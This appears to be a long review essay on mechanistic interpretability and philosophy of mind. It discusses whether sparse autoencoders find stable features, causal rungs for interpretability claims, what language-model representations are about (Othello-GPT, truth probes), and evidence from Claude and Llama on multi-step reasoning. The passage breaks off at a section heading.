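### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

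SAEs also raise the question of uniqueness, because their training starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed. They matched each feature in one SAE to a single feature in the other, making the matched vectors as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors were matched to the same partner, both with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees).

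By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Two larger ones trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in the other SAE responded to something unrelated. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in no other SAE.

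These percentages depend on the type of SAE and how it is trained. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller dictionaries, longer training and an older type of SAE. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had reported over 90% overlap for that older type. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or, less often, in almost none.

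Removing the features that recurred damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were rarer and more often responded to word fragments or punctuation.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different SAEs occupied much the same region of activation space. Three dimensions are enough to show how this can happen. Let one SAE have features along the axes, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and let another have

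(⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔).

Both sets consist of unit vectors at right angles, and both span the whole space, so a researcher comparing subspaces would call them identical. But the highest cosine similarity between a vector in one set and a vector in the other is ⅔, just under the threshold, so the two SAEs share no features. In the real SAEs, the region was large, with the unstable features effectively spread over about 60% of the available dimensions. Finding the same region again is therefore much weaker evidence than finding the same feature.

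Seeds also affect circuits whose parts are SAE features. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied SAEs that keep only the k highest-scoring features. When Li transferred a graph of the connections between features from one seed's SAE to another's, much of it disappeared because its features fell just below the second SAE's cutoff. Some of the disagreement between seeds may therefore come from where the cutoff falls.

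### Three rungs of causal claims

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that these problems have a common source, which is that researchers often don't specify what quantity they are trying to measure. They borrow a remedy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who arranged causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. Their example is a chat model that refuses harmful requests:

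1. *Association.* Do certain activations predict whether the model refuses? A good probe shows that refusal is decodable from a layer.
2. *Intervention.* Does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? A positive result holds for the tested conditions, and may not hold for a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the refusal.
3. *Counterfactual.* On one particular prompt that got past the model's refusal, what change in the activations would have made the model refuse?

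Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues apply this to the field's common methods:

| Method | What it supports | Rung | Claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A concept is decodable from a layer | Association | The model computes with the concept |
| SAE | A few vectors at a time reconstruct the activations | Association | The vectors are the model's own concepts |
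| Automatic feature label | The label predicts when a feature is active | Association | The feature stands for what the label names |
| Patching or circuit discovery | Changing some components changes the average output on the tested prompts | Intervention | These components are the mechanism |
| Steering | Adding a vector shifts behaviour | Intervention | The vector is the model's variable for a concept |

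Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that automatic labels can score well even on random structure, so a convincing label doesn't show that training put a concept there. They also object that a steering vector may mix several concepts, or may work through a shortcut that the model doesn't normally take. To show that a steering vector is a real variable of the model, a researcher would need to find that it transfers to new data, affects only the concept in question and combines properly with other interventions.

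They place claims of necessity on the third rung. A component was necessary for an answer if that answer, to that particular prompt, would have been different without it. Joshi and colleagues think such claims are largely unverifiable without extra information. That seems too pessimistic for a neural network. A doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient, but a researcher can run the same prompt with and without a component. Asiaee points out that nothing random happens inside the network between the two runs.

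It is hard to decide what to hold fixed when testing a causal claim about a representation. Suppose a backup attention head takes over when the main one is removed. If the researcher lets the backup respond, the answer stays the same and the main head looks unnecessary. If the researcher freezes the backup at its original activation, the answer changes and the main head looks necessary. Both experiments are sound, but they answer different questions. Counterfactuals about concepts are even harder, because a question like "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" has no definite answer until someone specifies which change in the activations counts as recognising harm.

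Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the rung of each method with the rung that the claim's wording suggested. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. But wording is an unreliable guide to what a researcher means. They sorted claims partly by verbs, and they treat "encodes" as a word that can suggest a counterfactual claim, while a researcher who uses "representation" in the loosest sense means by "encodes" only that the information is present. Joshi and colleagues accept that some of the gap between wording and evidence reflects convention, and they describe the exercise as a pilot.

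### What makes a variable recoverable?

Even the right kind of causal evidence is not enough if several answers fit it equally well. Causal representation learning studies when data and assumptions together determine which hidden variables produced a set of observations. The usual aim is to recover the variables up to their order and scale. For example, a method may label sentiment "variable 5" and double its values, but may not mix it with other variables.

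Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each coordinate represents a single property. Suppose a text's activation depends on its sentiment s and its topic t. An autoencoder could store the pair (s, t), or it could store (s + t, s − t) and recover s and t by adding or subtracting the coordinates and then halving. Both versions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but in the second, each coordinate mixes sentiment and topic.

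Sparse shift autoencoders, which Joshi and colleagues use as an example, add information by training on pairs of texts. Suppose one version of a representation has separate coordinates for sentiment and topic, and a second has coordinates for their sum and difference. If two texts differ only in sentiment, by an amount d, the first version changes by (d, 0) and the second by (d, d). A method that minimizes the number of coordinates that change will select the first version, and it will do the same for pairs that differ only in topic. But if every pair differs in both by the same amount, the first version changes by (d, d) and the second by (2d, 0). The method then selects the second version, which mixes sentiment and topic, and more pairs of this kind won't correct the error.

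This gives researchers a condition to check before they trust a feature. To claim that a direction represents sentiment and not topic, they need data in which sentiment varies while topic stays the same. The theory also assumes that a true set of variables exists, which is doubtful for a language model. Joshi and colleagues therefore make the weaker claim that researchers can recover only the distinctions that their data and interventions can reveal. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same and that only a magnet can tell apart.

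### An audit of unstated assumptions

If causal claims depend on such conditions, papers should state them. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether they do. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the evidence to single out the claimed cause. For activation patching, one is that the patch doesn't activate a normally inactive pathway, as happened in the hypothetical fact checker where DAS gave a misleading result. For SAEs, another is that the dictionary matches the model's own features and isn't one of many equally good alternatives.

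They chose ten well-known papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction, patching and probing, and a single coder rated each paper on four questions:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| What kind of claim does the abstract make? | 2 explicitly causal without saying what identifies the cause; 8 implicitly causal |
| Does the main text state its identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section; 6 partly; 4 not at all |
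| Does the paper test whether they could be false? | 0 fully; 3 partly; 7 not at all |
| Does it offer a performance score in place of the assumptions? | 5 yes; 3 partly; 2 no |

Lin and Liu see the central mistake as confusing the result of an intervention with the reason that result supports one mechanism over another. A patching effect or a high IIA gives only the result. The two papers that made this distinction were both about the failures of existing methods.

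Ten hand-picked papers can show that the omission occurs in prominent work, but not how common it is, as Lin and Liu acknowledge. They extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders and again found no dedicated section on assumptions. The larger audit adds little evidence of how common the omission is, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether a paper has such a section. The coders also agreed poorly about whether assumptions had been partly disclosed, with a kappa of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

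The proposal is more persuasive than the counts. Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, explain what identifies the cause, list the assumptions, test or at least challenge each main one, and say what would change if it failed. Following this proposal for the original indirect object identification circuit would have meant stating the assumption that the circuit included every route to the answer. Chen and colleagues later reported results that bear directly on that assumption, and readers would have known what would change if it failed.

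### When is a unique explanation necessary?

Many researchers don't think an intervention needs a unique explanation to be useful. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's features as a practical way to divide up activation space, without assuming the model uses exactly those features. Méloux and colleagues consider a similar view of circuits, in which an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the model. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

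Neel Nanda and colleagues (2025) propose a version of this view, in which interpretability is judged by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would do just as well on the chosen task but fail on the real one. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working on paraphrased questions, and probes on SAE features that failed on new kinds of data.

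Each side is right about some cases. The two formulations of mechanics predict the same result for every experiment, so choosing between them makes no practical difference. Similarly, two dictionaries that span the same subspace can be interchangeable for someone who only works with the subspace as a whole. But the circuits for the first and eighth boxes were not interchangeable, because they gave different results for prompts that a user might well type.

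Joshi and colleagues explain that how much of a representation must be uniquely determined also depends on the task. A method can mix the variables in a reversible linear way and still be good enough for classifying activations, because a new linear probe can undo the mixing. Steering may require only a concept's subspace, without the separate axes inside it. Editing a single fact requires the individual variable. So the pragmatists are right that direct tests of behaviour matter more than uniqueness for monitoring or steering a model on familiar kinds of prompts.

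Causal claims about a representation are weaker evidence when someone wants to guarantee that a model can no longer do something. In GPT-2, cutting one connection in a three-part chain had almost no effect, although the chain could do most of the task alone. A guarantee has to cover the other routes as well. Whether an explanation is the only one that fits matters most when the question is how the model reached its answer, because two algorithms can pass the same tests and still be incompatible explanations. Until an experiment distinguishes between them, a researcher can claim only what the explanations that still fit have in common.

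## What are a language model's representations about?

Even when a state passes every test described so far, it can be hard to say what it represents. Suppose researchers find a state in a language model that is active whenever a text concerns Canberra, and show that the model uses it to answer questions. The state could represent the city, what people believe about the city, or the word "Canberra". Philosophers use the term "content" for what a representation is about.

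It seems hard for a model that learns only from text to represent a city. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared such models to a superintelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways. The octopus learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and starts replying in one castaway's place. It can send the signals for "coconut" at the right moments, but it has never come across a coconut. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes a related argument that, because models learn to predict tokens, any beliefs they have are about statistical correlations between tokens.

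Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn that the goal of training does not fully describe what training produces. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, add that an octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the signals, as scientists do about things too small to see. They cite an experiment by Shai and colleagues (2024), in which transformers trained only on the outputs of a random process learned to track its hidden states.

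Many models now learn from images as well as text, but this doesn't settle what their representations are about. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) imagine a network trained on perfect recordings of everything that millions of people saw, heard and did. The network would still only predict the next piece of a recording. To decide whether it represents the world, we need a theory of what gives an internal state its content.

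### Information and causes

The simplest theories appeal to information. Fred Dretske defines a state as carrying the information that something is so if the state makes it certain under suitable background conditions. Other philosophers require only that the state make it more probable.

An activation that responds to the word "coconut" falls far short of Dretske's definition. Suppose there is a coconut nearby in 2% of conversations that mention coconuts and in 0.1% of other conversations. A coconut is then 20 times as likely to be nearby when the activation responds, but still very unlikely. Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that people often talk about things that are absent, past or fictional.

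Activations reflect lasting facts better than temporary ones. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes that could estimate a place's location from Llama-2's activations for its name. The model had learned only from text, but where a place is influences what people write about it.

Goldstein and Levinstein offer a similar reply to philosophers who require a causal connection. Cats cause people to write about cats, and the writing causes a model's cat-related activations, so a causal chain connects cats to the model. But a fact first leads people to form a belief, the belief leads them to assert something, and the assertion becomes tokens in a training set. Each of these causes the activation, so we can't tell from causation alone which one the activation represents.

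Jerry Fodor proposed a way to decide which of a thought's causes the thought is about. Zebras and mules with painted stripes both cause people to think of zebras, but the mules do so only because zebras do, so the thought is about zebras. By this test, a text model's activation for "cat" seems to be about the word rather than the animal. If people began to write "cat" when they meant dogs, the activation would still respond to "cat". But if it stopped responding to the word, it would also lose its connection to cats.

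Our argument is weaker when many different words lead to the same activation. Goldstein and Levinstein describe research on Claude 3.5 Haiku by Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who found that the same features were active for the same concepts in English, French and Chinese. So the link between such a feature and cats doesn't depend on any single word, though it still depends on people's beliefs about cats.

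A model's words may be meaningful even if its activations don't represent the world. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) argue that a name can refer to a person because of how a community has used it, even when the speaker knows almost nothing about that person. According to Millière and Buckner, Mandelkern and Linzen think a model's words could refer in the same way if the model counts as part of the community. The words would then refer because of their history, which would leave open what any state inside the model is about.

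### Structural correspondence

Structural theories explain what a representation is about by comparing relations within it to relations in the world. A map represents a city partly because its symbols are arranged like the city's streets. Researchers have found similar correspondences in language models. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared activations for colour words with a three-dimensional model of how people perceive colours and found a modest but statistically significant match.

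But correspondences are easy to find. Three activations in order along a line mirror three cities ordered from north to south, but also three kings ordered by reign and three prices ordered by size. Williams describes a more troublesome case, in which people's use of colour words mirrors the colours, and the model mirrors only that use. He therefore requires the model to exploit the correspondence: its processing must be sensitive to the relations between its internal states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match something outside it.

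Jack Merullo and colleagues (2024) found some evidence of this sensitivity. When a model named the capital of Poland, certain layers added a vector that changed the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other prompts could change "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases.

Whether a correspondence explains a model's success depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail at naming the capital but succeed at predicting what people write. Williams decides which of these is the model's task by looking at how it was trained.

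Pre-training rewards accurate predictions of text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose that "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Sydney" in 70% of the training texts and with "Canberra" in 30%. If the model gives these answers probabilities s and c, its average loss is

−0.7 ln s − 0.3 ln c.

The loss is lowest, at about 0.61, when the model copies the 70/30 split, giving Sydney 70% and Canberra 30%. A model that gave Canberra 90% and Sydney 10% would have a loss of about 1.64, so training would lower the probability it gives to Canberra, the correct answer.

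Developers usually fine-tune a chat model afterwards with human feedback. Raters compare its answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the chat model learns to produce answers that this network scores highly. Williams argues that a fine-tuned model can have the task of answering truthfully, since raters often look for honest and accurate answers.

A model that has only been through pre-training might still represent real geography as a step towards predicting text. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it could start from the real capitals and then introduce mistakes. Word statistics may not match the real capitals, since "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with the capital, Abuja. To test whether a model represents the real geography, Williams proposes adjusting a layer's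 geometry to match either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which adjustment improves the model's performance more. Better performance would mean better predictions of text for a pre-trained model and truer answers for a fine-tuned one.

We think the experiment would be more informative for the pre-trained model. If a layer feeds almost directly into the answer, moving Australia closer to Canberra in that layer would make a fine-tuned model more truthful regardless of what the layer had represented before, because the researcher would have supplied the right answer.

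Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) ran part of such an experiment on two pre-trained models. When they pushed the activations for a city away from those that matched its real coordinates, the models became worse at naming its country. But Williams notes that they did not test a rival structure based on word statistics. They also counted true answers as successes, although the models had learned only to predict text.

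### What training selects for

According to teleosemantic theories, the content of a state depends on what it was selected for. David Papineau illustrates this in *Teleosemantics* with monkeys' alarm calls. Monkeys run into trees when they hear one call, look up when they hear another, and look down when they hear a third. The calls mean that there is a leopard, an eagle or a snake, respectively, because the responses help the monkeys survive those dangers. A leopard call is false if there is no leopard, whatever caused the monkey to make it.

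Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can play the role of evolution. Training keeps changes to a model's weights that reduce its errors, much as natural selection keeps traits that help animals reproduce. They don't think it matters that mutations are random and training updates are not.

The comparison suggests that a model's states can have functions, but those functions could be to track text. There is a similar debate about what a frog's brain represents. Karen Neander holds that a toad's brain represents small, dark, moving objects, since its cells respond to these. Williams, following Nicholas Shea, argues that a frog's task is to catch flies or food, because snapping at small dark things persisted as a way of catching them.

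*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, concludes that the activations of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics. A forum post, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, explains what this would imply for errors. If a model's function is to predict text, then a model that continues a text with "the earth is flat" may be predicting well, and it misrepresents nothing "by its own lights".

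The dispute about fine-tuning is harder to settle. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that human feedback can select for states that carry information about the world, because raters reward factual accuracy. The ICML paper instead concludes that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) similarly objects that language models derive their connection to the world from their raters.

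A single rating often fits both descriptions. If a rater rewards "Canberra", the fact that Canberra is the capital explains the rater's belief, and the belief explains the reward. But a rater who thinks Sydney is the capital will reward "Sydney", and the model will change just as it would if the rater were right. This supports the ICML paper's conclusion for questions that raters answer from memory. The support is weaker when developers reward a model for writing code that passes tests, because the test results don't depend on what anyone believes about the code.

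Goldstein and Levinstein reach the most favourable conclusion, that language models meet key conditions of each kind of theory and represent the world. They accept that the conditions come in degrees and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of them. Their evidence is stronger that models have representations than that those representations have any particular content, because a state can carry information, affect the output and result from selection while being about people's beliefs rather than the world. The ICML paper argues that a model can be competent in ways that matter for understanding even if its representations are not about the world.

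In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant considers the model as a whole and treats it, like a map, as something people use to learn about something else. Resemblance can't fully determine what a map represents, because an inaccurate map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon. A user's intentions can't either, because someone who tries to find their way around Brussels with that map is misusing it. Philosophers can avoid both problems by appealing to norms about how people should use the map.

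The makers of a language model remove low-quality and offensive texts from its training data, then fine-tune it to produce answers they consider acceptable. Ruyant concludes that the model represents a class of "appropriate" texts that its makers have constructed, and that most of what it generates is a fictitious example of this class. If he is right, the model could still contain representations of the world, just as a novel about an invented detective can contain an accurate map of London.

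### Othello-GPT

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained Othello-GPT on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A legal move in Othello traps a line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own, and the trapped pieces then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the position of the pieces, which can be worked out from the list of moves but isn't written in it.

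Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and they were wrong only 1.7% of the time. But these probes were small neural networks, so they might have computed the board themselves from a record of the moves.

Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations so that the probes classified a piece as the opposite colour. The model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the edited board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, which is further evidence against memorisation.

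Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that linear probes on a model trained to predict Othello moves work far better when researchers label the pieces "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. This matters for the content of the representations as well as their format. If we swap the colours of all the pieces and whose turn it is, the legal moves stay the same, so the model doesn't need the colours to predict moves. A theory that ties content to use would therefore favour "mine" and "yours".

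Other researchers have suggested that Othello-GPT uses thousands of local rules instead of a few general principles. One rule might be that D3 is a legal move if it is empty, D4 holds an opponent's piece and D5 holds one of the player's own. Millière and Buckner report that some of the rules conflict, and that Othello-GPT combines them into a prediction that is usually right. This is evidence against Othello-GPT having a single, consistent model of the game. It may still represent the squares, since a rule like the one for D3 would need to use the states of three of them.

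Othello-GPT is good evidence that a network can learn to represent something that is never stated in its training sequences. It is weaker evidence about ordinary language. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the rules of Othello are like a grammar that permits only some sequences. The lists of moves also contain no false reports about where the pieces are, whereas ordinary text contains many false statements about the world.

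### Truth, belief and assertion

If a model learns from text that is sometimes false, a direction that separates true sentences from false ones may track something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark's truth directions came from short statements, many about cities and countries. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann (2024) tested whether popular methods of probing for truth still worked on other kinds of sentences. According to Millière and Buckner, probes trained on one set of statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements.

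A probe that had learned nothing useful would be right about half of the time. To do worse, it must have learned something that goes with truth in simple sentences and against it in negated ones. For example, suppose that a layer has one coordinate for whether a city and a country belong together and another for whether the sentence is negated:

| Sentence | Belong together | Negated | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
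| Paris is in France | 1 | −1 | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 | No |
| Paris is not in France | 1 | 1 | No |
| Paris is not in Japan | −1 | 1 | Yes |

A probe trained only on the first two sentences could use the first coordinate and get both right, but it would get both negated sentences wrong. Training it on all four wouldn't help, because no linear probe can classify them all correctly from these two coordinates. If a linear probe does work on new sentences of both kinds, the layer must contain something more, such as a coordinate for whether the whole sentence is true.

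Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) later proposed four standards for a state that resembles a belief:

- *Accuracy*: the state tracks the truth.
- *Coherence*: it is logically consistent. If the state gives "Paris is in France" a 95% chance of being true, it should give the negation 5%.
- *Uniformity*: researchers can decode it in the same way for different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it to produce its output.

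They argue that current methods don't meet these standards. But even a state that met them all might represent the share of people who believe a statement, rather than whether it is true. For simple statements, that share is usually a good guide to truth, and a model could store it in the same format for every subject and use it to decide what to write. The shares can also be coherent. If 95% of people believe a statement and the rest believe its negation, the shares add up to 100%. As long as everyone has a consistent opinion about every statement, the shares obey all the laws of probability.

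Researchers can try to separate the possible contents with statements on which they disagree:

| Statement | True | Widely believed | Often asserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People use only 10% of their brains | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Eiffel Tower is heavier than a banana | Yes | Yes | No |
| Santa Claus lives at the North Pole | No | No | Yes |
| The Earth is closest to the Sun in January | Yes | No | No |

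If a state is as active for the sentence about the banana as for the one about Paris, it probably doesn't track how often people assert things. Its activity for the sentence about the brain is harder to interpret. The state might correctly represent that people believe the sentence, or it might mistakenly represent the sentence as true because the model learned from people who believed it. Harding's misrepresentation criterion requires correcting the state, but that wouldn't settle the question until we had decided whether "correct" meant true or widely believed.

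### An experiment to separate them

Controlling the text that a model learns from would be the best way to separate truth from belief. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) recommends using small language models as "laboratory organisms" to study how training selects representations. Othello would suit such experiments because the true state of the board is always known.

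Researchers could train a model on lists of moves mixed with comments from spectators, such as "D4 is black". The spectators would all make the same mistake, such as forgetting that pieces trapped along a diagonal also change colour. They would also comment on some squares much more often than on others, whatever they believed about them. Whether a comment is true, whether the spectators believe it and how often they make it would then vary separately.

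The researchers would next look for a state that distinguishes true comments from false ones in games where the spectators are right, and then edit it in games where they are wrong. Suppose the state encodes D4 as black, and the researchers change it to white. If the state is about the board, the model should predict different moves, because the legal moves depend on where the pieces really are. If it is about what the spectators believe, the model should predict different comments but the same moves. If it tracks only how often people make a comment, the edit should change how often the model produces that comment, but not the moves it predicts or the answers it expects spectators to give when asked about D4.

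The researchers could then fine-tune one copy of the model to describe the real board and another to agree with the spectators. If teleosemantic theories are right that selection determines content, the same edit should then affect moves in the first copy and only comments in the second. If the edit still had the same effects in both, the fine-tuning would have changed the models' statements without changing what this state is about.

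The experiment would be harder to run on a model trained on ordinary text. Researchers could edit a state for the claim about the brain, then ask the model what most people would say and what a brain scan would show. But people who believe the claim also write about brain scans, so a change in both answers could still reflect what people believe. In Othello, the moves provide evidence about the board that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

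## Do representations found in a model show how it reasons?

A language model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. Or it may have learned only that "Austin" tends to follow text about capitals and Dallas. A representation of Texas in its activations is compatible with both explanations, because the mention of Dallas could activate that representation even if the model didn't use it to produce the answer.

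To show that the model reasoned by way of Texas, researchers need evidence for three claims:

1. *Representation*: some internal state stands for Texas, the intermediate result.
2. *Computation*: the model derives that state from the right inputs. If the prompt mentioned Oakland, the state would stand for California.
3. *Use*: later steps depend on the state. If it stood for California, the model would answer "Sacramento".

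These steps happen inside the network before it produces a word. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this written reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer.

### Tracing a two-step answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested all three claims on the Dallas prompt in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used attribution graphs, which trace how a model gets from a particular prompt to its answer. They first trained a transcoder with 30 million features to stand in for the model's MLPs, and labelled its features the way an SAE's features are labelled. The graph shows how strongly the active features affect one another and the output. Error terms make up for the transcoder's inaccuracies, and the attention patterns come unchanged from the original run. The researchers then removed the less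 important parts of the graph and manually grouped features with related meanings.

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-name features both promoted "Austin". The model also had a shortcut to "Austin" alongside this two-step route.

Because the graph describes an imitation of the model, Lindsey and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features that promote capitals hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features that promote capitals and left the Texas features largely unchanged. These results support the claim about computation. To test whether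 the model uses the Texas features, they replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and identified the California features that were active. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The researchers had labelled and grouped the features before they measured these effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. But their interventions hold the activations in earlier layers at fixed values, which guarantees that some of the changes in other features will match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. Even the change to "Sacramento" doesn't show how much the model normally relies on Texas, because strong enough California features might override the shortcut even if the model usually relied mainly on the shortcut.

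In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and they stress that even in these, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate measures how often the method worked, not how often Haiku reasoned in steps. On the other prompts, Haiku may have reasoned in steps that the graphs missed, or not in steps at all.

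### Intermediate results that a model could name

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports a larger set of experiments on newer Claude models. It uses word directions like those in the Jacobian-space comparison of vision and language models, each averaged over a thousand texts. These directions let researchers read an activation as a short list of words that it makes the model more likely to say.

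For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the activation's strengths along the "spider" and "ant" directions, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-step prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed as predicted in 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

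Swapping the intermediate concept (here, the animal) took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17%. This suggests that the model uses the animal before it has worked out the number of legs. If the animal swap worked only because the "spider" direction overlaps with the direction for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

Arithmetic also provided evidence about the order of the steps. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 reached the top of the list in that order, followed by the answer, 49. Activation patching confirmed that each value affected the calculation at about the depth where it appeared.

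These word directions account for little of the variance in an activation. The researchers made a probe for each intermediate concept from averages of activations, then split each probe into a part built from up to 25 word directions and a remainder. The word-direction part explained roughly 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed 61% of answers as predicted. Swapping the remainder changed 28%, but only 6% when the researchers kept the word directions at their original values. Lampinen and colleagues found the same mismatch between variance and importance in their small networks.

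Other experiments showed that a model may use a representation for one task and not for another. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The word "Spanish" appeared in the activations in both tasks, so a researcher who only read them would have had no reason to expect this difference. The model must have got its information about the language from elsewhere when it continued the passage.

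The method can only find concepts that the model has a single token for, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. These limits make failed swaps hard to interpret. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words such as "three". The model may do arithmetic on small numbers in another way, or it may represent those numbers in a form that doesn't match the directions for the words.

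### A circle that Llama doesn't rotate

Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a circle, which it could use to work out dates by rotation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model uses rotation to answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?"

One way to find the month six months after August is to arrange the months in a circle, start at August, two-thirds of the way round, and go another half turn to February. Another is to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 into February. Both methods give the same answer, but only the second distinguishes 14 from 2, because the two numbers share a point on a circle of twelve months.

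Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find where the last token's activations hold the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping either input had the predicted effect more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swaps of the answer became almost perfectly reliable. So this MLP seems to combine the inputs. The same layer also combined the inputs for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. But probes couldn't reliably find a circle of months at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

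The researchers then copied activations between tasks. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made Llama answer "February". Such predictions were right at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, they were right about as often as Llama normally answers correctly. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem made Llama answer 14, or sometimes 114. If we count answers like 114 as correct, the prediction held in over 60% of cases. Two questions with the answer "March" produced different numbers, 3 or 15, depending on the sum, and a point on the circle of months couldn't have carried that difference.

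This is stronger evidence than an ordinary IIA score because DAS searched for each task's subspace separately, without optimizing for activations from one task to work in another.

Llama adds using circles whose periods suit decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The numbers 4 and 14 are at the same point on the circle with a period of 10, but on opposite sides of the circle with a period of 20. The circle with a period of 2 represents only whether the sum is odd or even, which helps to separate 14 from 13 and 15.

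Most of this computation happens in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP. Switching off these neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the MLP reduced it only to 86%. Each neuron computes two values from its input and multiplies them. In about 17 of the 28, one value responds to the starting month, day or hour and the other to the number being added, so their product depends on both.

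There is good evidence that the model represents the sum, computes it and uses it. How it gets from 14 to February remains unexplained. The study also covers only one model and only questions that count forwards. Steering answers along the circles required ten times the normal strength, which suggests that later layers also rely on other information. Still, the circle of months was real and easy to find, and inferring the algorithm from it would have led to the wrong conclusion.

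### Do "reasoning features" track reasoning or its vocabulary?

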